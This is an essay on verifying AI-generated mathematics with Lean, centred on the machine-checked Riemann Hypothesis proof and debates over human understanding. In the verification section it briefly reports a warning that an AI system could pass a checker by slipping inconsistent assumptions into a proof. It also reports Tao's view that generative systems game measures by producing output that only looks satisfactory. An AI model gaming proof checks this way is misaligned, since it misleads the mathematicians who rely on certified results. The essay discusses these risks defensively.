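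The kernel's verdict depends on the axioms, the statements that a proof may use without proving them. Lean's library, mathlib, needs three, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists. The first treats two propositions as equal when each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an object from any collection known to be non-empty. The third makes two objects equal once a proof has grouped them as equivalent. An author can add more axioms, but each is another unproved assumption. Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, the word "sorry". *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that the Riemann Hypothesis was stated in Lean with "sorry" in place of a proof, and mathematicians could still formalise results that depended on it. If a "sorry" is left in a finished proof, Lean will still accept results built on it, but the list of axioms those results use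 will show it.

The kernel could still accept a proof of a false statement in two ways. One is that the logic it implements might be inconsistent, which would make it possible to prove anything. Hales addresses this worry by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory, extended with some very large infinite sets that standard set theory can't prove to exist. So a contradiction in that version of the type theory would also be a contradiction in a modest extension of the foundations most mathematicians already accept.

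The kernel might also contain a programming mistake, and Lean has had bugs. The usual safeguard is to run the same proof through kernels that different people have written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

### What a person still has to judge

Machine checking does not establish whether a formal statement means what its title claims. Suppose someone announces a proof that every whole number with a certain property is prime, but the formal statement contains a condition that no whole number can meet. The theorem is then true only because it applies to no numbers, and the kernel will accept it. On Lean Zulip (2025), a discussion forum for Lean's users, Jason Rute warned that an AI system could make a proof look believable in this way, using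 something as simple as inconsistent variables placed before the theorem. Rute also wrote that each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

A program called Comparator deals with much of this. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. Rute thought it was at best in beta at the end of 2025, but by February 2026 Commelin was recommending it on Lean Zulip (2026) as the way to verify AI-generated proofs. With such a tool, people no longer have to search millions of lines for a trick, but they still have to read the statement and any definitions it uses and decide whether these express the intended question.

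That can still be hard. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, and presented this as part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the code proves only "weak existence", roughly that some limit of a series of approximations exists, without establishing the properties the limit should have. The official problem description excludes such solutions unless they come with such properties. Woit is openly hostile to OpenAI's publicity, but anyone can compare the theorem with the official description. If he is right, the announcement is misleading even if every line of the proof is valid.

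The formal proof can also differ from the written one. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a real solution. But someone who studies the paper because Lean certified the result would be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

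On 12 November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, one of Lean's best-known advocates, published four questions to ask of any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Only the first requires a mathematician's judgement, since software can do most of the work on the others. Eight days later, mathematicians had an extraordinary proof to which they could apply all four questions.

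### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate gives about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays comparably small in ranges far too large for anyone to count the primes.

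On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also claimed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the statement to functions related to the zeta function. He released the proof in Lean, in 14 archive files, without a paper.

He based the approach on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for function fields, a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to work in. Stepanov's method constructs a function that vanishes many times over at each of the points to be counted. A function of limited degree can vanish only so often, so there can't be many points. But vanishing many times over is defined using derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In a note quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude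 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how ideas from a simpler setting led him and Claude to a substitute for differentiation, a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude suggested using about √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*, so a sum up to a trillion needs about a million links.

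Alpöge acknowledged in a footnote that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he expected the Lean code to settle any doubt.

That report and several others, including Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also described a written proof of more than 250,000 pages. The figure comes from another footnote, in which Alpöge joked that he had "amused" himself by trying to write the proof out and had "hit 250,000+ pages". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that he later apologised for the joke. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos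 ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that nobody yet knows how long a readable version would be.

The Lean code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, about seven times as many lines as mathlib. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would need about 23 years to read it all.

### What the checkers checked

The Lean and Mathlib communities took one day to certify that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed their joint statement of 21 November. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the communities confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, the library compiled, the code proved that statement, and the proof was valid. These four points closely match Buzzard's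 questions.

The question of the right statement was unusually easy to answer, because the statement was older than the proof and Alpöge hadn't written it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described how they defined the zeta function in mathlib and formalised the hypothesis there. In ordinary notation, mathlib's definition reads:

$$\text{for every complex } s:\quad \zeta(s)=0,\;\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\;\; s\neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

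The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians set aside. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes the point where the value is artificial. A mathematician can judge a line like this in minutes, but they also have to trust the definition of ζ beneath it. It helps that Loeffler and Stoll had already used the same theory to prove a known result, Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions.

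Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. His work matters because the organisation that develops Lean was in effect also vouching for its own software. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describe the log, which on 22 November stood as follows:

| Check | Problem it would reveal | Result |
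|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken or missing steps | No errors |
| Compare the five main theorems with the intended statements | A weaker or altered claim | Match, with two separate tools |
| List the axioms | A hidden assumption | Only the three standard axioms |
| Rebuild on an isolated machine | Tampering or an unreliable build | Identical proof file, over 61.5 billion bytes |
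| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Invalid reasoning | Accepted |
| nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted in about 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, another independent checker | The same | Accepted in about 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean, a further checker | The same | Accepted; five files first hit a limit on the number of steps and passed when Sutherland raised it |
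| Lean's own kernel on the whole exported proof | An error in how the files fit together | Still running |

Dozens of other people also built the library without errors and obtained the same proof file. The communities ran their checkers on an export containing only a record of the proof's steps, so that malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere. Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This helps check whether the theorem is stated correctly, since a subtly wrong version would probably not lead to them.

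Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs have unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is nearly right, but independent programs can also share a flaw if they implement the same faulty logic. According to Mint, the joint statement addressed this by noting that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. (ENTER.CO attributes the guarantee to nanoda and con-leche instead.) Such a guarantee depends on assumptions, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Still, the remaining doubt is far smaller than the 1% that the Kepler referees left. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that something was wrong was approximately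 zero.

The certificate has a limited scope. The joint statement covers the classical Riemann Hypothesis. The five theorems in Sutherland's log also include versions of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the closest relatives of the zeta function, but none for the wider families of L-functions that number theorists study.

The people who certified the proof seem to have exercised real judgement about its correctness. They had the relevant information and the skill to use it, and they put their organisations' names to the answer. They could have refused, and would have had a plain reason to if the comparison tools had found a different theorem or an extra axiom. They made that judgement without reading the proof, as advocates of machine checking had said would be possible. By contrast, a reader has to follow the argument in Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival proof to find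 out whether it works. Masullo had written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI assistance, and mathematicians were still working through it after they had accepted Alpöge's proof. Comparing the speed of the two is not fair, because Masullo himself regards his draft as unfinished.

### Correct, and still unexplained

Checking the proof did little to help anyone understand it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. In early December the Fields medallist James Maynard said he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft guide to the methods. Alpöge said he intended to understand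 the argument and write it up properly. He expects it to become much simpler.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". When they were written, a correct proof nearly always came with an author who could explain it, so nobody had to ask whether the prize was for the proof or for the ability to explain it.

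Critics of machine checking can take the case as evidence that correctness is not enough. Advocates mostly agree, and the joint statement itself looked forward to expositions of the new ideas. But they reply that checking should come first, because researchers who know a proof is correct can study it without fear of wasting years on a mistake. Buzzard goes further. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), he recalls realising nine years earlier that he no longer trusted many human mathematicians on technical details. If he is right about them, it is unfair to compare a machine that understands nothing with a referee who understands everything, because the referee often misses things too.

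Machine checking and human understanding can also go together. In August, Claude found a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, including Alpöge, studied the work while another employee and Claude formalised it in Lean. The result was small enough for people to absorb.

The Riemann proof is a poor guide to how checking will work at scale. Dozens of volunteers spent a day on it because it settled the most famous open problem in mathematics. At the same effort per result, the more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would occupy the group for about two years. Software could do most of that work, but people would still have to read the statements, and few results have a one-line statement that independent experts wrote in advance. Research often introduces new concepts. If an AI system writes both the definitions and the proof,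 a specialist has to study every definition the theorem depends on, which may take longer the more novel the work is. The review time *a* in the earlier arithmetic falls sharply for a problem like Riemann's, but it may fall very little for a theorem about newly defined objects.

### Findings that have no formal statement

Software is the field closest to mathematics in this respect, because a programmer can sometimes state exactly what a program should do and prove that it does, though the proof covers only what was stated. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes testing a version of the compression program zlib that had been verified in Lean. The tests found a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program ran on.

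Most research is much further from a formal statement than this. Suppose an AI system analyses a clinical trial and reports that a drug lowers blood pressure. Lean could certify that the reported average follows from the recorded measurements. It couldn't certify that the nurses recorded them accurately, that the patients took the drug, or that nothing else explains the drop, because what happened in the trial can't be derived from axioms.

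Monperrus wants automated checking for science, law and medicine as well as for code. In those fields the checker would have to be a rerun of the analysis, a statistical test or another AI model. Any of these might catch many mistakes, but none can guarantee the conclusion as a proof assistant's kernel can.

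## The case that understanding catches up later

Some mathematicians and philosophers think that producing research quickly delays human understanding but doesn't end it. When a proof checker accepts a proof that nobody can explain, researchers can still study it later, with AI systems helping to explain it. On this view, a backlog of correct results that nobody yet understands is tolerable.

The position is strongest for results that come with a proof. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls a 1999 thought experiment in which Yehuda Rav imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that could decide any properly stated problem a mathematician typed in. Rav argued that mathematicians want more from a proof than a verdict, because proofs contain methods, constructions and links to other problems that the theorem alone doesn't show. People who had only PYTHIAGORA's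 verdicts would have nothing to study. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, by contrast, contains every method the AI system used, however much padding surrounds it.

Mathematicians also have practice at this kind of work. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes that Tao made when he was much younger. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. But those papers had one author with a recognisable way of thinking, so understanding one helped a reader understand the next. Tao notes that current AI tools reveal little about how they reach a solution, particularly when companies keep the workings of their models secret.

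Medicine offers a precedent outside mathematics. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and that they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works.

### The right proof and the first proof

A backlog shrinks only if somebody works on it, and mathematicians get little credit for doing so. The topologist William Thurston raised the problem in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, which Tao quotes. Thurston wrote that mathematicians should measure success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly", not by filling a quota of theorems. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but few newcomers could follow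 his write-ups. Within a few years people were leaving the subject and warning students away because they thought he would leave no good questions to answer, though he believed plenty remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on building and explaining the background that other people would need to prove theorems of their own.

This is one man's recollection, and people leave fields for many reasons. But mathematicians left a subject in which one person was working faster than the rest could absorb, even though his theorems were correct and he was available to explain them. If AI has the same effect on more fields, too few people may remain to work through the backlog. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that students and early-career researchers now have to consider that an ambitious AI user might solve their problem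 first.

Tao explains why neglecting exposition used to do less harm. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique. Other researchers took up the technique, students learned it, and eventually somebody wrote the textbook. Mathematicians could reward people for solving problems, and the rest usually followed. An AI system can supply the solution without a community forming around the technique or anyone writing the textbook. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He expects AI to trigger this because generative systems optimise for output that looks satisfactory, which makes them good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for, and because AI companies profit from achievements they can quote.

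He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for exposition, refereeing and the slow work of finding the right proof of a result. As a rule of thumb, he proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. He would consider a proof incomplete if no person can explain it, even if it has been checked in Lean. AI companies have a stake in this too, since their models learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries tidying.

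Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT take the point about credit further in an essay summarised in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). They compare mathematicians to the citizens of a city that uses gold as money. Strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, and once anyone can make gold, it stops working as a currency. Etingof and Gerovitch think explaining and teaching should earn the recognition that new theorems used to earn. Etingof discloses that he has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and says his views predate the job. Neither essay gives evidence that universities or journals have begun to reward exposition in this way.

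### Correct results as potential progress

Heidari and Mohseni base a policy on the idea of a backlog. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument will still hold as models improve. They count a verified finding as understood only when members of the research community can also explain, defend and contest it. They hold that science progresses when people understand more of the world, so an unexplained result is "potential" progress until people can explain, criticise and build on it. If science instead progressed by accumulating knowledge, every correct AI result would be progress.

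They divide understanding into comprehension, critical assessment and the retention of skills, and they think that relying too much on AI erodes critical assessment and skills sooner than comprehension. This makes catching up harder, because a good explanation may help people comprehend a proof but won't enable them to find its weak points or reproduce the argument without AI.

They propose practical rules for managing the backlog. A paper that reports an AI-found result should state whether anyone can explain why it holds, and anyone who relies on an unexplained finding in an argument should say so. Funders should pay for explanation as research. Researchers should first explain the findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, that many other findings depend on, or that bear on the purpose of research.

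Such labels would make sign-off more honest. An editor who approves a theorem as "verified, not yet understood" claims only that the statement is the right one and that the kernel accepted the proof, and the editor can judge both. Colleagues can also catch a false label. Heidari and Mohseni observe that nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking an AI system, but anyone can question the researcher in a talk or an examination to find out whether they can defend the result unaided.

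Tao's rule of thumb is stricter, since he would hold back a result that Heidari and Mohseni would accept with a label. Under his rule, whoever produced the result must explain it before it takes up anyone else's time. Heidari and Mohseni's rule lets people use a correct result sooner but leaves the explaining to the community, which may never do it.

Heidari and Mohseni also answer the objection that science has always lost understanding. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and hardly anyone does by hand the calculations that statistical software does. They reply that when researchers gave up a task, the understanding usually passed to specialists or toolmakers whom colleagues could question. When an AI system takes over a task, there may be no person who still has that understanding. They think mathematicians came to accept the computer proof of the four-colour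 theorem partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. An AI system's proof may have no strategy that anyone has understood. They acknowledge a gap in their rules, which address universities, journals and funders, although AI companies publish many of the results.

### Which results people have caught up with

The clearest success is the unit distance counterexample of May 2026, which settled a problem Erdős had posed eight decades earlier. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post. Mathematicians checked the proof themselves and published their digested version on the day of the announcement. Will Sawin of Princeton soon sharpened the result, TensorFeed reports, showing that the number of unit distances among *n* points can grow like $n^{1.014}$. At that rate, 1,000 times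 as many points give about 1,100 times as many unit distances. Erdős had expected the exponent to approach 1 as *n* increases.

But mathematicians who published an explanation on the day of the announcement must have had the proof before the public did. So OpenAI's best-understood result was explained before its release, as Tao recommends, and it doesn't show that people will catch up on results that companies release without explanation.

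Mathematicians have also caught up quickly when an AI system reused known ideas. Scientific American reports that they analysed a result by Astra, another OpenAI model, and found it less novel than it first appeared. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, summarised the argument on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow and called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Explaining the result meant tracing it to the earlier papers, a connection that OpenAI's first press release seems to have missed.

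The Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI announced on 8 September, is the hardest case for the idea that understanding follows on its own. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours. Lean accepted the formal proof, and the mathematicians NPR spoke to thought the result was correct. But two weeks after the announcement James Maynard, one of 25 Fields medallists who had signed a letter protesting AI companies' conduct, said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the 166-page paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones, but thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

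Two weeks is a short time to judge, since referees can take years to review a long technical paper. Readers also had to deal with a mismatch between the Lean proof and the written paper, which Anders Hansen's team found, so explaining one doesn't explain the other.

On 20 November, Understanding AI reports, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. This doesn't prove that people had absorbed OpenAI's paper, because the two had been working on the problem with AI tools before OpenAI took it up. Readers of their earlier paper, which gave preliminary results, could also ask an author about it. Buckmaster admitted to NPR that he had rushed that paper out and that the writing was poor, but he said that "at least the introduction has all the key ideas".

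OpenAI followed in October with a release that news reports variously put at 722 results, 372 or "more than 350", mostly because they were counting different things. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company's repository holds 722 manuscripts in 372 families, and a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, so if each family answers one of them, it succeeded on about 9%. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

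OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of the results and claimed within days to have formalised 300 of the main ones, or about four-fifths of them if each family has one main result. It withdrew three manuscripts because of an elementary error and amended several others. thezvi (2026) notes that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. This supports checking results by machine before anybody spends time explaining them.

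Checking the release took much less work than understanding it. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but said he hadn't understood any of them. Lee tells of a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". This is only one reader's reaction to one paper, but he is a specialist in the problem.

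Tao thinks authors help readers most by describing their insights and false starts. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families and did not publish the prompts for each problem. But it promised to pay for workshops on understanding major AI results, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it also promised to improve the exposition of future releases. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's independent advisory group described the release as the start of a process and said that people still need time to fit the work into existing mathematics.

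The most famous result in the release, the "quasi-Riemann" theorem, shows how that process can go. The Riemann Hypothesis amounts to saying that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 1/2, and the theorem sets a higher limit. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that gets thinner at greater heights. One OpenAI manuscript claims a limit of 7/8, and another proves the weaker limit of 11/12. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes up to $10^{24}$. Ignoring smaller factors, the standard estimate of that count could be off by around $10^{21}$ with a limit of 7/8, $10^{22}$ with 11/12 and $10^{12}$ under the full hypothesis.

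*A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that people edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it readable. On 22 October Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said he believed that manuscript was correct, although he and others were still reviewing the argument and its sources. Dunn was well placed to read it, because the proof draws on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed. The version he thought was correct had the weaker theorem and the better exposition. Less than a month later, Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis superseded both limits on where the zeros are. The methods behind those limits may still be worth learning, but they now compete for attention with a stronger result.

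### Learning from a machine without an explanation

In these cases, understanding came quickly when an expert already knew the underlying ideas. It is less clear whether people can learn an idea that a machine found first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any person.

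The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to concepts, and collected board positions that illustrated each one. They kept the concepts that could help a weaker version of AlphaZero play better, and compared them with human games to pick out ones that seemed new. Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of these positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's lines of play for them, and tried fresh positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the fresh positions than on the first set.

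The grandmasters learned from worked examples without written theory, which suggests that people can gain understanding from a backlog even when nobody has written a good explanation. But there were only four of them and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. The researchers had also discarded concepts that a weaker machine couldn't learn. The result shows that people can learn some of the concepts a stronger system uses, but it doesn't show how many. Chess also gives quick feedback, whereas someone studying an AI proof in a new area of mathematics may not know for months whether they have understood it correctly.

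### Is the backlog shrinking?

Nobody keeps a count of verified results that people can't yet explain, although the labels that Heidari and Mohseni propose would make one possible. Judging by OpenAI's figures alone, the backlog seems to have grown during 2026. The company published one major result in May, ten in August, one in September and 372 families in October. If three specialists needed two weeks to digest each family, the October release would take 2,232 weeks of expert work, enough to occupy 45 mathematicians full-time for about a year.

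That estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because mathematicians don't have to digest results one at a time. Once they find the natural general form of a theorem, understanding it can cover dozens of special cases. Later results can also make earlier ones unnecessary, and a field can ignore results that nobody needs. Heidari and Mohseni accept that no community can understand all of science. Their rules are meant to leave unexplained only the results whose failure would do least harm.

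AI may also speed up explanation. People working with AI began simplifying the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis almost at once. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a team at Anthropic cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 76,000 in five days. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents formalised Alessandro Masullo's rival 940-page draft within days of its appearance. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole claim rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis. A reader working alone could have spent months finding that step.

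But explanations written by AI need checking too, and Lean can't check them. Its kernel can confirm that a shortened proof still proves the same theorem, but not that an English account of the proof identifies the idea that makes it work. AI summaries do contain errors, and readers who can't follow the formal proof have no independent way to notice them. Lee asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the October results, and it described at least one of the high-profile papers as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. A student relying on that answer would have rejected a correct result if the paper is sound, or learned more from ChatGPT than from OpenAI's release if it isn't.

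Some explanations make checking easier by marking what they haven't established. Michael Rubinstein's AI-written account of the Riemann proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page version that lists the steps it takes on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the Lean code line by line. Readers can use these links to test individual claims, but an account could get every claim right and still give the wrong reason why the theorem is true.

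A better test is whether someone who has read the explanation can use it. Sawin improved the exponent in the unit distance result, which he could hardly have done by repeating a summary. Tao's imagined talk tests the same ability on a smaller scale, because an audience of experts can ask questions that the explanation didn't anticipate. An hour's talk to five experts on each of the 372 October families would take 1,860 hours of listening, about two weeks' work for 30 people. That is manageable, but each talk also needs a speaker who has spent weeks or months learning a proof that someone else's machine found. Whether enough mathematicians volunteer will depend heavily on whether their universities count it as research.

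## The case for slowing research to the pace of understanding

Paying and crediting people for explanation would raise the number of results they can absorb, but AI companies can increase their output much faster. Some mathematicians therefore want to hold research to a pace that people can follow. Institutions could refuse to sign results that haven't been properly reviewed, although the rubber-stamp argument assumes they would sign them anyway. The ten reviewers who can properly review 30 results a week could sign 30 and let the other 270 wait, which would keep each signature as reliable as before.

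The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A field that holds back a sound result for a year loses a year's use of it, but if it accepts results so fast that its students leave or never learn to do the work, it loses the people who could have judged later results, and replacing them takes many years. Anyone who doubts that machines can do all the checking and that understanding will catch up later has a reason to risk delaying sound results to avoid losing those people.

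### What mathematicians have asked for

The best-known protest is *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a letter that 25 Fields medallists published on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that producing true-or-false verdicts "at faster and faster pace" could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without taking time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. The letter is good evidence of what leading mathematicians fear, but the medallists propose no limit, deadline or rule and don't ask anyone to stop, so a company could agree with all of it and change very little.

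The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out three months earlier, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It asks mathematicians to consider whether a small or non-proprietary tool would do, and if not, whether their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". It also asks professional organisations to insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues, and suggests that they require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-produced work. Under these rules people could still find results at any speed, but the results would count only after referees had reviewed them. The declaration is voluntary, and its drafters acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions.

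Weinreich (2026) goes furthest in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, arguing for total opposition to AI in mathematics. He points out that mathematicians were producing papers faster than they could absorb them even before AI, and that editors often struggled to find a single referee for excellent work. He also argues that people can't keep up by digesting what machines write, because writing up a proof yourself is an irreplaceable step in understanding it. He wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI. If AI use becomes mainstream anyway, he suggests that journals replace authorship with "co-ownership", open to anyone who demonstrates an authoritative understanding of a paper. He estimates that explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can take an entire graduate course, so OpenAI's October release alone might need 372 courses.

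About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich after he circulated his essay, and the Association for Human Mathematics grew out of their replies. The association has 752 members, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, and they pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing. The pledge protects the members' judgement, but it can't slow anyone who hasn't signed.

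The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is closer to the companies. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who also signed the medallists' letter. Hairer (*Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, 2026) writes that OpenAI's response to the letter prompted the group's creation, but that its members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say beyond confidentiality. Rai (*OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, 2026) reports that OpenAI excluded the pace of its internal mathematical research from the subjects the group would advise on.

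Members could still offer unsolicited advice, and they did eight days later. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. The group has no power over any company, and OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central premise.

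AGMAI's other recommendations favour speed. After more than 600 mathematicians answered its survey, it advised companies that do have significant results to release them "as soon as possible", along with the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the cost, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also advised companies to help pay for the work of understanding any result that nobody understands, with non-profit institutions deciding where the money goes. The cost might discourage careless releases, but probably not by much. At $5,000 for a week of a specialist's time, the earlier estimate of 2,232 weeks for the October release comes to about $11 million. A large AI company can easily afford that, and specialists would still be scarce.

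Preprint servers and conferences can impose limits without any company's consent. arXiv has already tightened its rules, and the computer-vision conference CVPR capped each author at 25 papers for its 2025 meeting. Such a cap restrains only the most prolific authors, and the total can keep rising as more people submit. Requiring authors to review in proportion to what they submit would help reviewing keep up with submissions. If each paper needs three ten-hour reviews, its authors could be required to do 30 hours of reviewing, however quickly AI helped them write it. Even then, a venue that can handle only 30 of 300 papers has to choose which ones to read, and the easiest ways are to hold a lottery or go by the author's name.

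Other proposals concern the pace of AI development itself. They include the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on pace, and international cooperation. These steps would affect research output only indirectly, by delaying the systems that produce it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closer to the question of whether people can keep up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports his view that confidence in monitoring AI systems, more than the systems' capability, will increasingly set the pace of progress. But people could monitor a model well without understanding the theorems it proves.

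### A delay in practice

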